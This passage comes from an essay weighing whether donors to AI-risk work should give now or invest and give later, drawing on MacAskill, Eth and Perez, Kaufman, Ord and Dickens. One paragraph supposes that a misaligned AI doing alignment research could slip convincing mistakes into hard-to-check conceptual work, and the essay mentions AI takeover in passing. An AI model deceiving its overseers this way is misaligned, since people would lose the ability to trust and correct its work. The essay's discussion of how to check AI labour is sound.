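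Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects the claim completely in a response that a commenter named Denkenberger quoted under Carol N's post. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend as quickly as possible to make it go well. He argues that by the time the investments have paid off, everyone will be dead, humanity will have lost in some other way, or things will be going well and funding will be plentiful. In each case, it will be too late for money to change the outcome. Mowshowitz accepts that people may hedge and may invest for their own use, but says that investing in AI to give later could speed up the danger. Denkenberger agreed that MacAskill had hardly talked about risk in the podcast.

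Mowshowitz leaves out the case MacAskill cares about, in which the intelligence explosion is under way and its outcome is still open. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that governments and companies would face a series of consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions. Some of those decisions would come late enough for a donor's invested money to influence them. But in the abstract, which appears in Forethought's *Our research*, the two also caution donors who wait, arguing that people can't always leave these challenges to future AI systems and suggesting things to do now.

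Carol N replied to Denkenberger that MacAskill and Mowshowitz disagree about what is at stake. MacAskill believes that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so aiming for the best of them matters far more than survival alone. Carol N calls this the "narrow target" view.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average future in which it survives is 20% as good as the best possible one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.2% of the best future's value, while raising the average quality by one point, from 20% to 21%, adds 0.8%, four times as much. A donor who accepts numbers like these might well save for the period when people decide who gets power and how to use new technology, since that may be when her money can best affect the quality of the future.

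This reply explains MacAskill's position but doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection about AI risk research. Research meant to prevent an AI takeover has to be done before AI systems are able to take over, however much the futures in which humanity survives differ. A donor who shares MacAskill's view has a good reason to save for other purposes, such as wider access to AI or better political institutions. But Mowshowitz's objection mostly succeeds for research on preventing a takeover, except for work that AI systems could complete quickly during the explosion, while people were still in control.

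### What AI workers would change

A foundation that wants to fund ten times as much research today has to find roughly ten times as many people who can do it. It has usually funded the best ones already, and new organisations need managers, offices and a reputation. This is one reason that, in the earlier square-root example, spending $100 million in one year did only about a third as much good as spending $10 million a year for ten years.

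An AI system that can fully replace a human researcher would remove this penalty. If there were enough useful problems, a foundation could get about ten times as much work done by running 10,000 copies instead of 1,000. The saved $100 million would then do as much good as the steady giving, even if it hadn't grown and each dollar bought no more research than before.

However, the shortage of people could turn into a shortage of computing. AI systems need chips to do research, and during an intelligence explosion the AI companies would want those chips for their own work. If they and thousands of newly rich donors are bidding for the same computing, the price of AI labour could stay high just when the donor wants to buy it. So MacAskill's argument depends on AI labour becoming not only powerful but also cheap enough for charities.

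MacAskill and Davidson also discuss "differential intellectual development", which means directing AI researchers to the fields where progress is most useful. Their examples include defence against biological weapons, information security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model). They also suggest neglected fields that need no laboratory, such as population ethics (how to compare futures with different numbers of people) and social choice theory (how groups can combine their members' preferences). If AI can do this kind of work, some of the philosophy that Dai expected to take decades might take much less time and could start later.

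Anything made mostly by thinking, such as software or drug designs, would also become cheap compared with land, energy and physical goods. Rules written for slower progress would stop making sense. For example, a patent gives an inventor about 20 years of monopoly to recover research costs, which is far too long if AI makes research cheap and a decade of progress takes a few months. MacAskill and Davidson expect a window of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt to the new prices faster than large institutions do. They also ask how to avoid a world in which only a small elite can use superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. A donor could presumably help by paying for other people's access.

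MacAskill suggests that a donor could even hand the running of her foundation to "some aligned AI". Manifund's more basic objection is that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. It would rather spend the money while people still have some power, and use the AI systems that can already do many of the tasks.

This objection goes too far if it treats all use of AI labour as a loss of control. A foundation could employ a million AI researchers and still have people choose the projects, check the results and decide when to stop paying. The objection is much stronger when the AIs are doing alignment research. MacAskill's foundation needs an aligned AI to run it, so somebody must already have solved at least part of the alignment problem. Otherwise, the donor is paying for alignment research by systems she can't trust.

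Some alignment work would be safer to hand over to AI than the rest. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an abstract on Forethought's research page, distinguishes empirical research (experiments), conceptual research (theory and judgement), and direct work to make a particular system more aligned. People can check an AI's experimental result by rerunning the experiment. A long argument about what alignment should mean is harder to check, and a misaligned system could slip a convincing mistake into it. A donor who plans to buy AI labour later should therefore at least fund methods for checking that labour now, along with enough alignment research to make the first AI researchers trustworthy. The more AI systems already help with safety research, the stronger the case for spending some of the money today.

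### Learning to give away large sums

MacAskill's main worry is that giving well on a huge scale may require slow learning in the real world, in which case he thinks his whole argument might fail. A funder makes grants, waits to see what happens and uses the results to make better grants. If each round takes a year and depends on the one before it, even a million AI researchers can't finish ten rounds in a month.

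Manifund thinks new organisations need time to work out what to do, find people who want what they offer and earn the trust of outsiders. Funders need practice too, and the more they give now, the more past grants they can evaluate. Manifund doubts that a donor can go quickly from giving small sums to giving huge ones. It cites MacKenzie Scott, who has given away billions since her divorce from Jeff Bezos, as the classic example of someone who tried, but offers no evidence that her grants went badly.

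The foundation with $10 billion illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that whatever it hasn't given by the end of 2029 grows tenfold, and that it then spends everything over three years.

| Given by the end of 2029 | Yearly giving until then | Yearly giving afterwards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about $150 million | about $32 billion | about 215 times |
| 40% | about $1.2 billion | $20 billion | about 17 times |

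If a funder can double its yearly giving once a year without making much worse grants, the first foundation needs nearly eight years to complete its increase, and the second, which gives more now, needs about four. Both would take too long for a short intelligence explosion, but the second would come much closer to finishing in time. If AI systems can find, check and manage the grants, both foundations might expand as fast as they like. The objection therefore holds to the extent that grants depend on human trust and on results that take time to appear.

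Some projects take years for physical reasons. Denkenberger's examples include growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wants this work finished well before AGI because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher around that time. He acknowledges that MacAskill and Davidson discuss projects with long lead times. Even a donor who otherwise agrees with them should fund such projects early.

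MacAskill divides philanthropy into ordinary giving, investing to give more in the coming years, and spending now on whatever will help a donor give more, faster and better, at the crucial time. Manifund quotes him as saying that "things in that third category will often actually look the best". These might include training grantmakers, founding organisations that could use a great deal of money later, or building the software to manage thousands of AI researchers. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts that the new AI money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it. If so, such preparation would also make other donors' money more useful.

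Manifund argues that ordinary giving and preparation are quite similar, since an ordinary grant also helps an organisation grow and teaches the funder something. This is true of many grants for AI risk research. For example, a new laboratory may produce useful results this year and be ready to direct AI researchers in 2030. It is less true of a grant that pays an established researcher to finish a paper. But if most good grants both produce results now and prepare for later, MacAskill's own reasoning supports giving more than a small fraction now, provided there are enough good grants to make.

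MacAskill thinks the opportunities worth taking now are limited, at "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". Manifund replies that people will spend $20 billion on the 2026 American elections and probably much more in 2028, and that having wise leaders in government during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. Elections have fixed dates, so money saved until 2030 can't affect the one in 2028. But the size of the total is a weak argument for adding to it. By Manifund's own rule that impact is proportional to a donor's share, $100 million would buy 0.5% of the influence in a $20 billion election. American law also bars charities from supporting candidates, so money already in a foundation or donor-advised fund can't go to a campaign. Manifund's other suggestions include buying Hampshire College, presumably as a joke, and giving $100 million to its own regranting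 programme, from which it would benefit.

MacAskill and Davidson also note that spending too much can attract grifters or distort a field. This risk is a reason for caution now, when a few large grants could overwhelm a small research community. It is also a problem for their own plan, because many donors would release enormous sums within a few years, when AI systems could write any number of plausible grant applications.

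A donor who saves 95% of her money also has to worry about value drift, especially if she becomes a hundred times richer. Even with a donor-advised fund, she could lose interest in AI risk and recommend grants to other causes, such as an opera house. MacAskill and Davidson suggest irrevocably handing control to an independent foundation with a constitution that limits what it can do. If the constitution names today's priorities too exactly, the foundation can't respond to what people learn, and much of the option value of waiting disappears. But a vague constitution leaves the foundation's grants subject to drift in the trustees' values instead of the donor's.

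### Why small donors are different

MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A foundation with $10 billion could fund most of the best existing projects in a year or two. But someone with $10,000 can give all of it to one project that still lacks money, so they don't need to wait for AI workers to create more opportunities. If large foundations follow MacAskill's advice and save, they'll also leave more of today's good projects for small donors to fund.

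The 2019 post recommended investing to a small donor who was balancing gifts against savings and her own needs. In the comments, its author wrote that funding AI work straight away seemed "really good" for a donor who cared only about doing good and thought the available opportunities were sensible bets. The first donor's shares are partly a pension, so she may have good reasons to keep them whatever happens to AI risk research.

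## The case for funding now

In a 2025 essay, the AI safety researchers Daniel Eth and Ethan Perez argued that people who own shares in a leading AI company and plan to donate some of them to reduce AI risk should consider selling most of that portion and donating the proceeds now. MacAskill, by contrast, would have most large donors keep their AI shares until AI systems can put the money to use.

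They accept that the shares may do very well, but they think a dollar given later will do so much less good than one given now that even growth far above the market's won't make up for it. In the break-even rule, that means a high return and a very low g. They say they are "somewhat confident" of this and that the essay is one-sided because most of their readers already know the reasons to wait.

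Like Manifund, they expect other AI investors to crowd out a donor who waits, and they think high returns go with short timelines. But some of their reasons for hurrying are about what early money does, and would apply even if no other donors were coming.

### Early money as an investment

Eth and Perez compare a donation to a share in a fast-growing company. An organisation funded this year can hire people, who can then train next year's recruits, so it will be larger and able to use more money in every later year. Training programmes grow the same way, because some trainees become good enough to supervise others.

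ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, is a good example of a programme that received funding early and later grew. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) quotes Alexander Berger on its history. Berger runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI risk research. His organisation first gave MATS $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project by some students. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

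If the funder had invested the $250,000 instead and it had grown tenfold every five years, it would have been worth about $6.3 million by 2026. That would pay for a lot of training, but it wouldn't provide researchers who already had several years of experience. Still, the first grant doesn't account for all of MATS's success, since MATS needed much more money to reach its present size. A funder also chose this example after it had succeeded. To compare early grants with the stock market, a donor would need the average result of all the small, speculative grants from that time, including those that failed.

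Coefficient Giving now agrees with Eth and Perez about timing. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) argues that organisations need time to hire and make plans, so money today is worth more than money in two years. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. One of its aims is to have organisations ready to use new donors' money well.

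In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that his organisation's spending on technical safety research, roughly $50 million in 2024, had been "too slow" and that the organisation was now trying to catch up. It had struggled to hire senior staff, and its earlier technical grants had been disappointing. Berger thought it had been slow to notice that better AI systems were making the research more productive.

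This only partly supports Eth and Perez. As they would predict, a funder that held back couldn't expand as soon as it wanted to. But Berger also expected the returns to technical research to keep growing over the next few years, which is a reason to wait. A dollar spent on experiments in 2024 may well have done less good than the same dollar in 2026. The stronger case for earlier spending is that more researchers and grantmakers would have been ready to use the later money.

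Eth and Perez also think good projects are already short of money. They suggest looking through the projects on Manifund, where some promising ones have raised only part of what they need. Coefficient Giving estimates in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it can usually offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last grants it makes with Good Ventures' money. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some kinds of work, such as the work of certain conservative policy groups. Many grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

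Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit donors when it published this estimate, so it had a reason to be optimistic. The estimate is of the value of giving in 2025 and isn't direct evidence about 2030. It matters for timing because new donors would probably fill these gaps first. A donor who waits until they arrive could lose the advantage of being one of the few alternatives to Good Ventures.

### Why policy money may have to come early

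The case for funding now is easier to make for policy than for research. A laboratory can buy more computing next year, but an adviser needs several years to get to know the officials who will write a law. Eth and Perez expect an AI accident or some other event to create an opening for legislation, perhaps with little warning. Politicians will then turn to people they already know and trust.

Laws can also start small. Eth and Perez point out that the American Civil Rights Act of 1957 was limited but set precedents for the much stronger acts of 1964 and 1965. They hope CAISI, a small US government centre for AI standards and testing, will grow in a similar way. Many modest laws never lead to stronger ones, and these examples don't show how much an extra donation speeds up the first law. But if a weak AI law had to come seven years before a strong one, a donor who wanted the strong law within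 ten years would have only three years to help pass the weak one.

Eth and Perez estimated in 2025 that AI safety advocates spent about $10 million a year trying to influence American policy, while major figures in the AI industry had announced plans to spend over $100 million opposing regulation. Many of the advocates' opponents own technology shares too. If both budgets grow tenfold, the advocates will still be outspent ten to one, and contesting a bill will cost ten times as much.

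They also expect money to matter less once voters care about AI. Almost nobody chose a candidate in 2025 because of AI policy, so politicians had room to listen to experts and lobbyists. After a serious accident or mass unemployment, politicians might follow public opinion instead. This could be good for safety, since advocates would need less money to get a popular law passed. But a donation saved until then would still be less useful than one that had already helped an organisation become a trusted source of advice.

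Influencing policy got harder in 2024. Berger saw less appetite for AI safety than in 2023 and a better organised lobby against regulation. He was unsure how much of this was inevitable, and wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by going too far. The original version of a Californian AI bill seems to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. So early funding can also make influence harder to gain, if advocates use it to push for a law before they have enough support.

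Policy work also affects the advice on where to keep money. Eth and Perez advise shareholders not to put the proceeds of a sale in a donor-advised fund unless they are sure they will support only 501(c)(3) organisations, the US charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts. These charities can do only limited lobbying, and Eth and Perez think some policy work outside this category is so much better that it is worth giving up the tax relief. MacAskill defends donor-advised funds on the assumption that the best recipients will be registered charities, so he doesn't account for the policy work these funds can't support.

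One suggestion for shareholders who haven't decided when to give is to sell private shares when they get the chance and buy shares in public companies such as Nvidia or Google. They would still gain from an AI boom, and could sell quickly if a good opportunity to give appeared. Holders of private shares may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale.

### Kaufman's example

Returns also diminish within each year, so Eth and Perez want donors as a group to avoid giving the field too little now and too much later. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, quantified this while deciding how much to donate that December. Jeff Kaufman helps run the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to detect new pandemics early. He usually gives half his income, but he was considering donating from his savings too, because many Anthropic employees who share his aims might soon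 have a lot to donate.

In his example, other people will give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. He has $200,000 to give. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits it evenly between the two years, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The $100,000 he could give in either year would add 9% to the charity's funding this year, but only 1% next year.

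A logarithm gives a simple illustration of the value of a budget, though Kaufman doesn't use a formula. Every doubling of the budget then adds the same amount of good, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $10 million to $20 million, so the good an extra dollar does is inversely proportional to the size of the budget. Adding the logarithms of the two years' budgets, and leaving out investment growth, gives these results.

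| What the donor does | Budget this year | Budget next year | Good added by the $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it all now | $1.2 million | $10 million | 0.182 |
| Splits it evenly | $1.1 million | $10.1 million | 0.105 |
| Gives it all next year | $1 million | $10.2 million | 0.020 |

Giving the full $200,000 now does about 1.7 times as much good as splitting it and nine times as much as waiting. For waiting to do as much good, the money would have to grow tenfold in a year, to $2 million. If the donor gives most of it now and is deciding only when to give the last dollar, that dollar would have to grow to $8.33. Even a very successful AI investor shouldn't expect returns like these in twelve months.

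Most of this result comes from the assumption that other people's giving will rise tenfold. In a comment on the post, Vasco Grilo estimated annual funding related to effective altruism, the movement many of these donors belong to, at about $900 million. A tenfold rise across the board would mean $9 billion in 2026. Grilo also argued that the largest funders should already have moved money from years when it does less good to years when it does more, so it would be surprising if the value of an extra dollar fell sharply in a single year.

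The actual rise seems to be large but well short of tenfold. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic together gave about $490 million in 2025 and expected to give $1.7 billion in 2026, about 3.5 times as much, though it warns that some money may be counted twice. If a charity's funding rises at the same rate, then in the logarithmic example a small sum held for a year must grow about 3.5 times to do as much good as giving it now, which is far more growth than most investors can hope for.

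The money might also never arrive. Michael Dickens, another commenter, guessed a 50% chance that Anthropic would never sell shares to the public, because it might go out of business or AGI might come first. Another commenter noted that employees can also sell shares privately, so donations could still come without a public sale. Kaufman accepted that Anthropic could fail, that its employees might have to wait years to sell, and that they might prefer other causes.

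This uncertainty greatly reduces the growth needed to justify waiting. If there is an even chance that others give $10 million next year and an even chance that they give only $1 million again, a small gift next year does on average 55% as much good per dollar as one now. The money then needs to grow by only about 82% for waiting to do as much good as giving now. But an Anthropic shareholder can't count on her shares growing if other donors give little, which is when her money would do the most good per dollar. Suppose her shares triple if the other donations arrive and lose half their value if they don't. Waiting then does on average only 40% as much good as giving now, although the shares gain 75% on average.

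The urgency also depends on the charity. David Manheim pointed out that money from Anthropic's employees probably won't help Pause AI, a group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models can expect plenty of it. The prospect of that money therefore gives a donor to Pause AI much less reason to hurry.

Kaufman told a commenter that his argument was more about smoother funding, which is usually much more valuable to a project, than about how quickly the value of extra money falls. For example, a charity whose budget will rise from $1 million to $10 million can use an extra $200,000 in the first year to hire some of the managers it will need once the rest of the money comes.

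The logarithmic example values each year's budget separately, so it leaves out how spending this year can improve spending next year. Suppose that $100,000 spent on preparation this year lets the charity make good use of 1% of next year's $10 million that it would otherwise have wasted. That alone is worth as much as another $100,000 spent well next year. Kaufman wishes he had given more to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, before Open Philanthropy began funding it. He doesn't say what the charity could have done with the extra money, so we know his current view on timing but not how large the benefit would have been.

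### Whether donors will be wiser in a year

A commenter on Eth and Perez's essay objected that donors will know more in a year about where to give, and may regret what they gave this year. The commenter thought people were likely to miss this. They had put a good part of their wealth into a donor-advised fund and later concluded that the best opportunities were ones the fund couldn't support. They considered the objection substantial but didn't think it outweighed the reasons for giving now.

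Another comment gave an example with invented numbers. A donor's favourite project is X, and she thinks $1 for X today is as good as $1.70 for X in a year. But if she keeps the money, she can give it to something else if she changes her mind, so $1.40 that she can give to anything next year is as good as $1.70 that she has to give to X. She should therefore wait if she expects a return above 40%. If she were certain to stay with X, she would wait only for a return above 70%.

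A return of 58% a year, which produces the tenfold growth over five years in earlier examples, falls between the two. So the freedom to change her mind could be the reason a donor with AI shares waits. At ordinary returns, she should give now even after counting the value of that freedom. The example gives no reason why a dollar for X loses value so quickly. If it's because other AI investors will also give to X, a donor who expects higher returns should also expect a larger loss.

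Several commenters replied that donors will be wiser next year mainly because of what people do in the meantime. A grant this year produces results that its donor and everyone else can learn from, especially if the work is new and others are still wary of it. A trial, for example, produces no evidence unless somebody pays to run it. One commenter advised donors to list the questions whose answers would completely change their plans and to fund projects that could answer them.

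Donors also learn by having to choose. Someone told the owner of the donor-advised fund that trying to make the best possible donation that year, instead of postponing the decision, might have led them to the political opportunities sooner. Another OpenAI shareholder sold some shares and directed grants for the first time, totaling about $460,000. The donor later thought that one $100,000 grant should have been half as large and that a $25,000 grant had been a mistake, so they regretted about $75,000, or 16% of the total. They also decided to concentrate on researchers whose work they knew well, which could improve much larger gifts later.

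This is one person's judgement, made soon after the grants and before much of the research could have produced results. Long experience can mislead donors too. Coefficient Giving has made AI grants since 2015, and it was too slow to expand when conditions changed, partly because its early technical grants had disappointing results. So learning by giving works best if a donor keeps making some new grants, because what she learned from the old ones may no longer be true.

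### Too few people to choose the grants

Money can't reduce AI risk until someone finds a good use for it, and Luke Muehlhauser argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that too few people can do this. Muehlhauser works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving and was advertising jobs there. He expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. If the organisation hires one person fewer, he says, those millions usually "just sit in an account for another year".

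Hazell, who used to work there, guesses that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He regularly saw proposals that looked good enough to fund but were rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to examine them. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend for the same reason. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

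This is a serious objection to giving to a large funder that already has more money than it can spend. If a donation will sit in the funder's account for a year, the donor might as well keep it in her own, where it could grow and she could still change her mind.

But she can give to an organisation directly. The blogger Scott Alexander told lukeprog that he could name five groups, including MATS and the AI evaluation group METR, that could each make good use of another $10 million. He has also helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes people on temporarily and gives out millions of dollars after they investigate for a month or two. He couldn't see how this could be worth doing if Coefficient Giving was desperate for grantmakers and these groups still needed money.

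Muehlhauser answered that some groups want money from other funders, which is scarcer, and some are waiting for his team to look at them. Others could use more money, but not well enough to meet the standard of his organisation, Coefficient Giving. For an outside donor, the first two explanations are reasons to give now. If she already knows a group well, she may be able to help it before a large funder has time to examine it.

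Others doubted that grantmakers were the problem. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that there were about 50 of them for 1,400 people working on AI safety, or one for every 28, and suggested that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that they spend a lot of time creating new organisations, so the number of people already in the field is a poor guide. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* similarly reports that Coefficient Giving and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see.

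More money can attract some of the missing people. One of Eth and Perez's commenters had stopped working on AI safety because jobs outside the leading AI companies paid too little for the family life they wanted. Another objected that many capable people would do the work for less than $50,000 a year, and described a six-month grant of £10,000 that led to one of the most popular pieces of research on a specialist forum. If both are right, early money can still buy a lot of research, but how much depends on whether funders spend it on new people or on higher salaries for people they already support.

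Money can also pay for finding projects and people to run them. *What's wrong with grantmaking* proposes choosing projects separately from the people who run them, so that someone with a good idea doesn't also have to lead an organisation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already pays $1,000 for ideas that it publishes and $10,000 for full proposals, and then helps to find funders and leaders. Such work needs to start before the largest donations arrive. A shortage of grantmakers is therefore a reason to spend early on finding and training them, but not to rush out money that nobody is ready to use.

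The shortage can ease fairly quickly. In 2025, a commenter on Eth and Perez's essay argued that Open Philanthropy could already afford to spend ten times as much, and saw no particular reason to expect its constraints to disappear in a year or two. By September 2026, the organization, now called Coefficient Giving, had simplified its approvals and hired more people, and was on track to nearly triple its yearly commitments. It still named staff time as its main constraint.

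### Money spent in haste

Making grants faster may make them worse. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* describes early 2022, when money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was pouring into effective altruism. It quotes a post from that April about people who boasted that they only had to pretend to care about a cause to get a grant, and about online groups for gaming the application process. These stories were second-hand, and FTX collapsed later that year, before anyone could find out how common the problem was. A commenter said FTX's fund had awarded only $150–200 million in total, some of it to bioscience firms with no clear connection to the movement.

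The collapse also showed the danger of preparing for money that hasn't arrived. Dickens thought people had relied far too heavily on FTX's wealth being real. If Kaufman's charity hires managers this year for a budget of $10 million and then receives only $1 million, it will have to dismiss them. An early donation makes growth smoother only if later donations follow, so it would help to spend it first on things the charity can use with either budget.

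Funders are already moving faster. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The organization took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A commenter on lukeprog's post asked whether funders should lower their standards of investigation instead of hiring more grantmakers. Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, standards were already lower than a year before.

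A quick decision can be a good one, and it is too early to judge the mathematicians' institute. But if early money helps good organisations grow, it can also help harmful ones. Another commenter on the post thought Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. A donor who gives to the wrong AI laboratory may do harm beyond wasting the money, because she can't undo the growth she paid for.

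The mistakes of 2022 are a reason to give carefully, but not clearly a reason to wait, since a donor who saves everything may have to give it away in a hurry later. She would be most exposed to those mistakes if she tried to give everything away this year. If she starts now, she can take several months over each grant.

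## The case for spreading the money, and what the models recommend

A donor can pay for some kinds of work this year and save money for others. The philosopher Toby Ord explains which kinds should come first in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He expected work on existential risks, which are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, to take decades.

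### Which work should come early

Ord thinks detailed research on one threat usually does more good if people do it late, because they understand a threat better as it gets closer. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe and then learn that another part of AI was more dangerous, that policy work mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Hanson makes much the same argument for waiting, but Ord also describes other work that loses value with every year of delay.

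Someone should check whether a field is heading in the right direction before it trains hundreds of specialists for the wrong problem. Ord calls this course setting. Skills, political influence and well-run organisations last for years, so people who acquire them early can use them for longer. Like Eth and Perez, Ord expects recruitment to compound, and he thinks an hour spent on it early could well produce 100 hours of work later. But he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values or collapse.

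Ord was least certain about research that has to be done in sequence. Deep research may need a long series of steps, just as builders have to finish the ninth storey of a skyscraper before they start the tenth. This is a reason to start some of it early, but he didn't know how early. Examples from business suggested a couple of years at most, whereas Dai later thought the philosophical work on AI might take a century.

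Ord considers it quite plausible that specific research is worth less than a tenth as much now as later, and that work on growth or direction is worth ten times as much now. In 2014, he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, because experts in a recent survey gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and the leading researchers among them gave 2050. Money invested at 5% grows to 3.4 times its value in 25 years. If a later dollar for research also does ten times as much good, waiting is worth 34 times as much as giving now, provided the money arrives in time. But if a later dollar for growth work such as recruitment does a tenth as much good, waiting is worth about a third as much. So a donor who accepted these numbers should have funded recruitment immediately and saved the money she meant for research.

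A commenter on the essay argued for doing at least some research early, because interesting research attracts people who want to do research rather than just talk about it, and because researchers learn things from working on a problem that they could never learn by planning. Ord accepts that early research can have such benefits, but he counts them as growth or course setting. That classification matters less to a donor than the benefits themselves, so a grant for experiments that brings in good newcomers may be worth making early, even if later AI systems make the results obsolete.

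Another commenter thought early work would matter more because there would be so little of it. Suppose researchers do 10 units of safety work in the next 10 years and 1,000 units in the next 50, and the value of the total rises with its logarithm. If AI arrives in 50 years, an extra unit adds about 0.001 whenever somebody does it. Someone else pointed out in reply that, in that case, an early unit only leaves harder problems for later researchers. But if AI arrives in 10 years, an early unit adds about 0.1, and a unit in year 20 adds nothing. Early arrival doesn't need to be very likely for this to be a good reason to do some direct research now.

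Ord still favours a mixture, although forecasters now expect transformative AI much sooner. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, his median date for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives 3 to 100 years from now. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. But he says safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today than his 2014 essay suggests.

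His example of slow work that succeeded is AI governance, the study of how institutions should handle AI. When Ord met the political scientist Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Like MATS, this example was chosen after it had succeeded. In January 2026, a moderator of the forum where Ord had posted his essay asked readers whether they should have put more into growth and less into research over the decade. One commenter leaned towards yes, because the community still lacks the talent and power that big problems require, but nobody offered a measurement.

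### Now or in a century

Ord hoped that someone would build quantitative models of these effects. Such a model has to compare the good done by the last dollar spent in one period with the good done by the first dollar spent in another. A donor should spread her money over time unless she could spend it all in one period and the last dollar would still do more good than the first dollar spent in any other.

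In 2020, Michael Dickens modelled a donor who wants to maximise the total wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, and who can spend her whole budget on reducing existential risk either now or in 100 years. In his model, each halving of the yearly risk costs twice as much as the last but doubles the expected length of the future. These effects cancel out, so every dollar does the same amount of good, and the donor should wait if the interest rate is higher than the yearly chance of extinction.

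This is the break-even rule with g equal to 1. Dickens used published estimates of the annual chance of existential catastrophe, which averaged 0.23% and went as high as 0.71%. At 0.23%, humanity has a 79% chance of surviving the next 100 years. Money invested at 5% a year grows about 130 times over that time, so giving it then does roughly 100 times as much good as giving now.

The model assumes that the benefits of spending last forever and that nobody else will spend anything. Dickens found that relaxing these assumptions could change the result completely. Suppose that the donor has $1 billion, the yearly risk is 0.2%, and the first halving of that risk costs $10 million. If other people spend $100 billion on the problem over a century, she should wait only if her investments earn more than 3.2% a year. If they spend $1 trillion, that threshold rises to 5.5%. And if the benefits of spending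 last only a century, she may do best to spread her money over several centuries, because money spent in one century can at most remove that century's risk.

For a donor to AI risk research, the estimate of yearly risk matters most. Dickens noted that if advanced AI would make later spending useless, the donor should add the chance of its arrival to the chance of extinction. With the 9.7% yearly loss from the earlier examples, she again needs a return of about 10.8% to justify waiting. Under the model, the case for saving is strong when the risk is spread over centuries, but giving now is better at ordinary returns if AGI is likely to come soon.

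### Spending by the decade

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, replaced the single choice with one decision per decade over 200 years. In the model, all AI safety donors act together. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. Both quantities follow log-normal distributions, so a value more than twice the median is as likely as one less than half of it. Humanity survives if the donors have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, and goes extinct otherwise.

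The donors choose the schedule with the highest expected welfare. Welfare is zero if humanity goes extinct, and otherwise it is the logarithm of the money the donors have left. The inputs are their starting capital, the investment return, and a median and a spread for each of the two uncertain quantities.

If the median date for AGI is about 2050, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers, the best schedule peaks at around 30% of capital per decade, or 3% a year. If the median is 100 years away, the donors spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is only ten years away, they spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year after that if AGI hasn't arrived. Shorter timelines therefore mean faster spending, which was the intuition Dickens wanted to check, but the rates stay low. Even with a ten-year median, the donors reach the median date with about half their money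 unspent.

The main reason is probably the value of leftover money. A simplified version with a single decision and no investment growth shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the donors have 100 units of money. Surviving with all of it scores 4.6 and surviving with half of it scores 3.9, so spending 50 units is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival by a relative 18% or so, say from 50% to 59%. Most people would gladly spend half the money for a much smaller improvement. Taken literally, the formula even gives survival with one unit of money left no higher score than extinction.

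William Kiely made a similar objection in the comments. He argued that if friendly AGI gives humanity an enormous future, the money donors have left is trivial, and they should maximise the chance of getting there. Dickens replied that an earlier version of the model did that. In that version, donors spent a much larger share of the budget each decade, and under some conditions they spent everything at a certain point. He added the value of leftover money because he wanted to know whether timelines would still matter when donors had something else to spend money on, and he didn't claim that the change made the model more accurate. A donor who cares only about preventing a catastrophe shouldn't take 5% a year as an upper limit.

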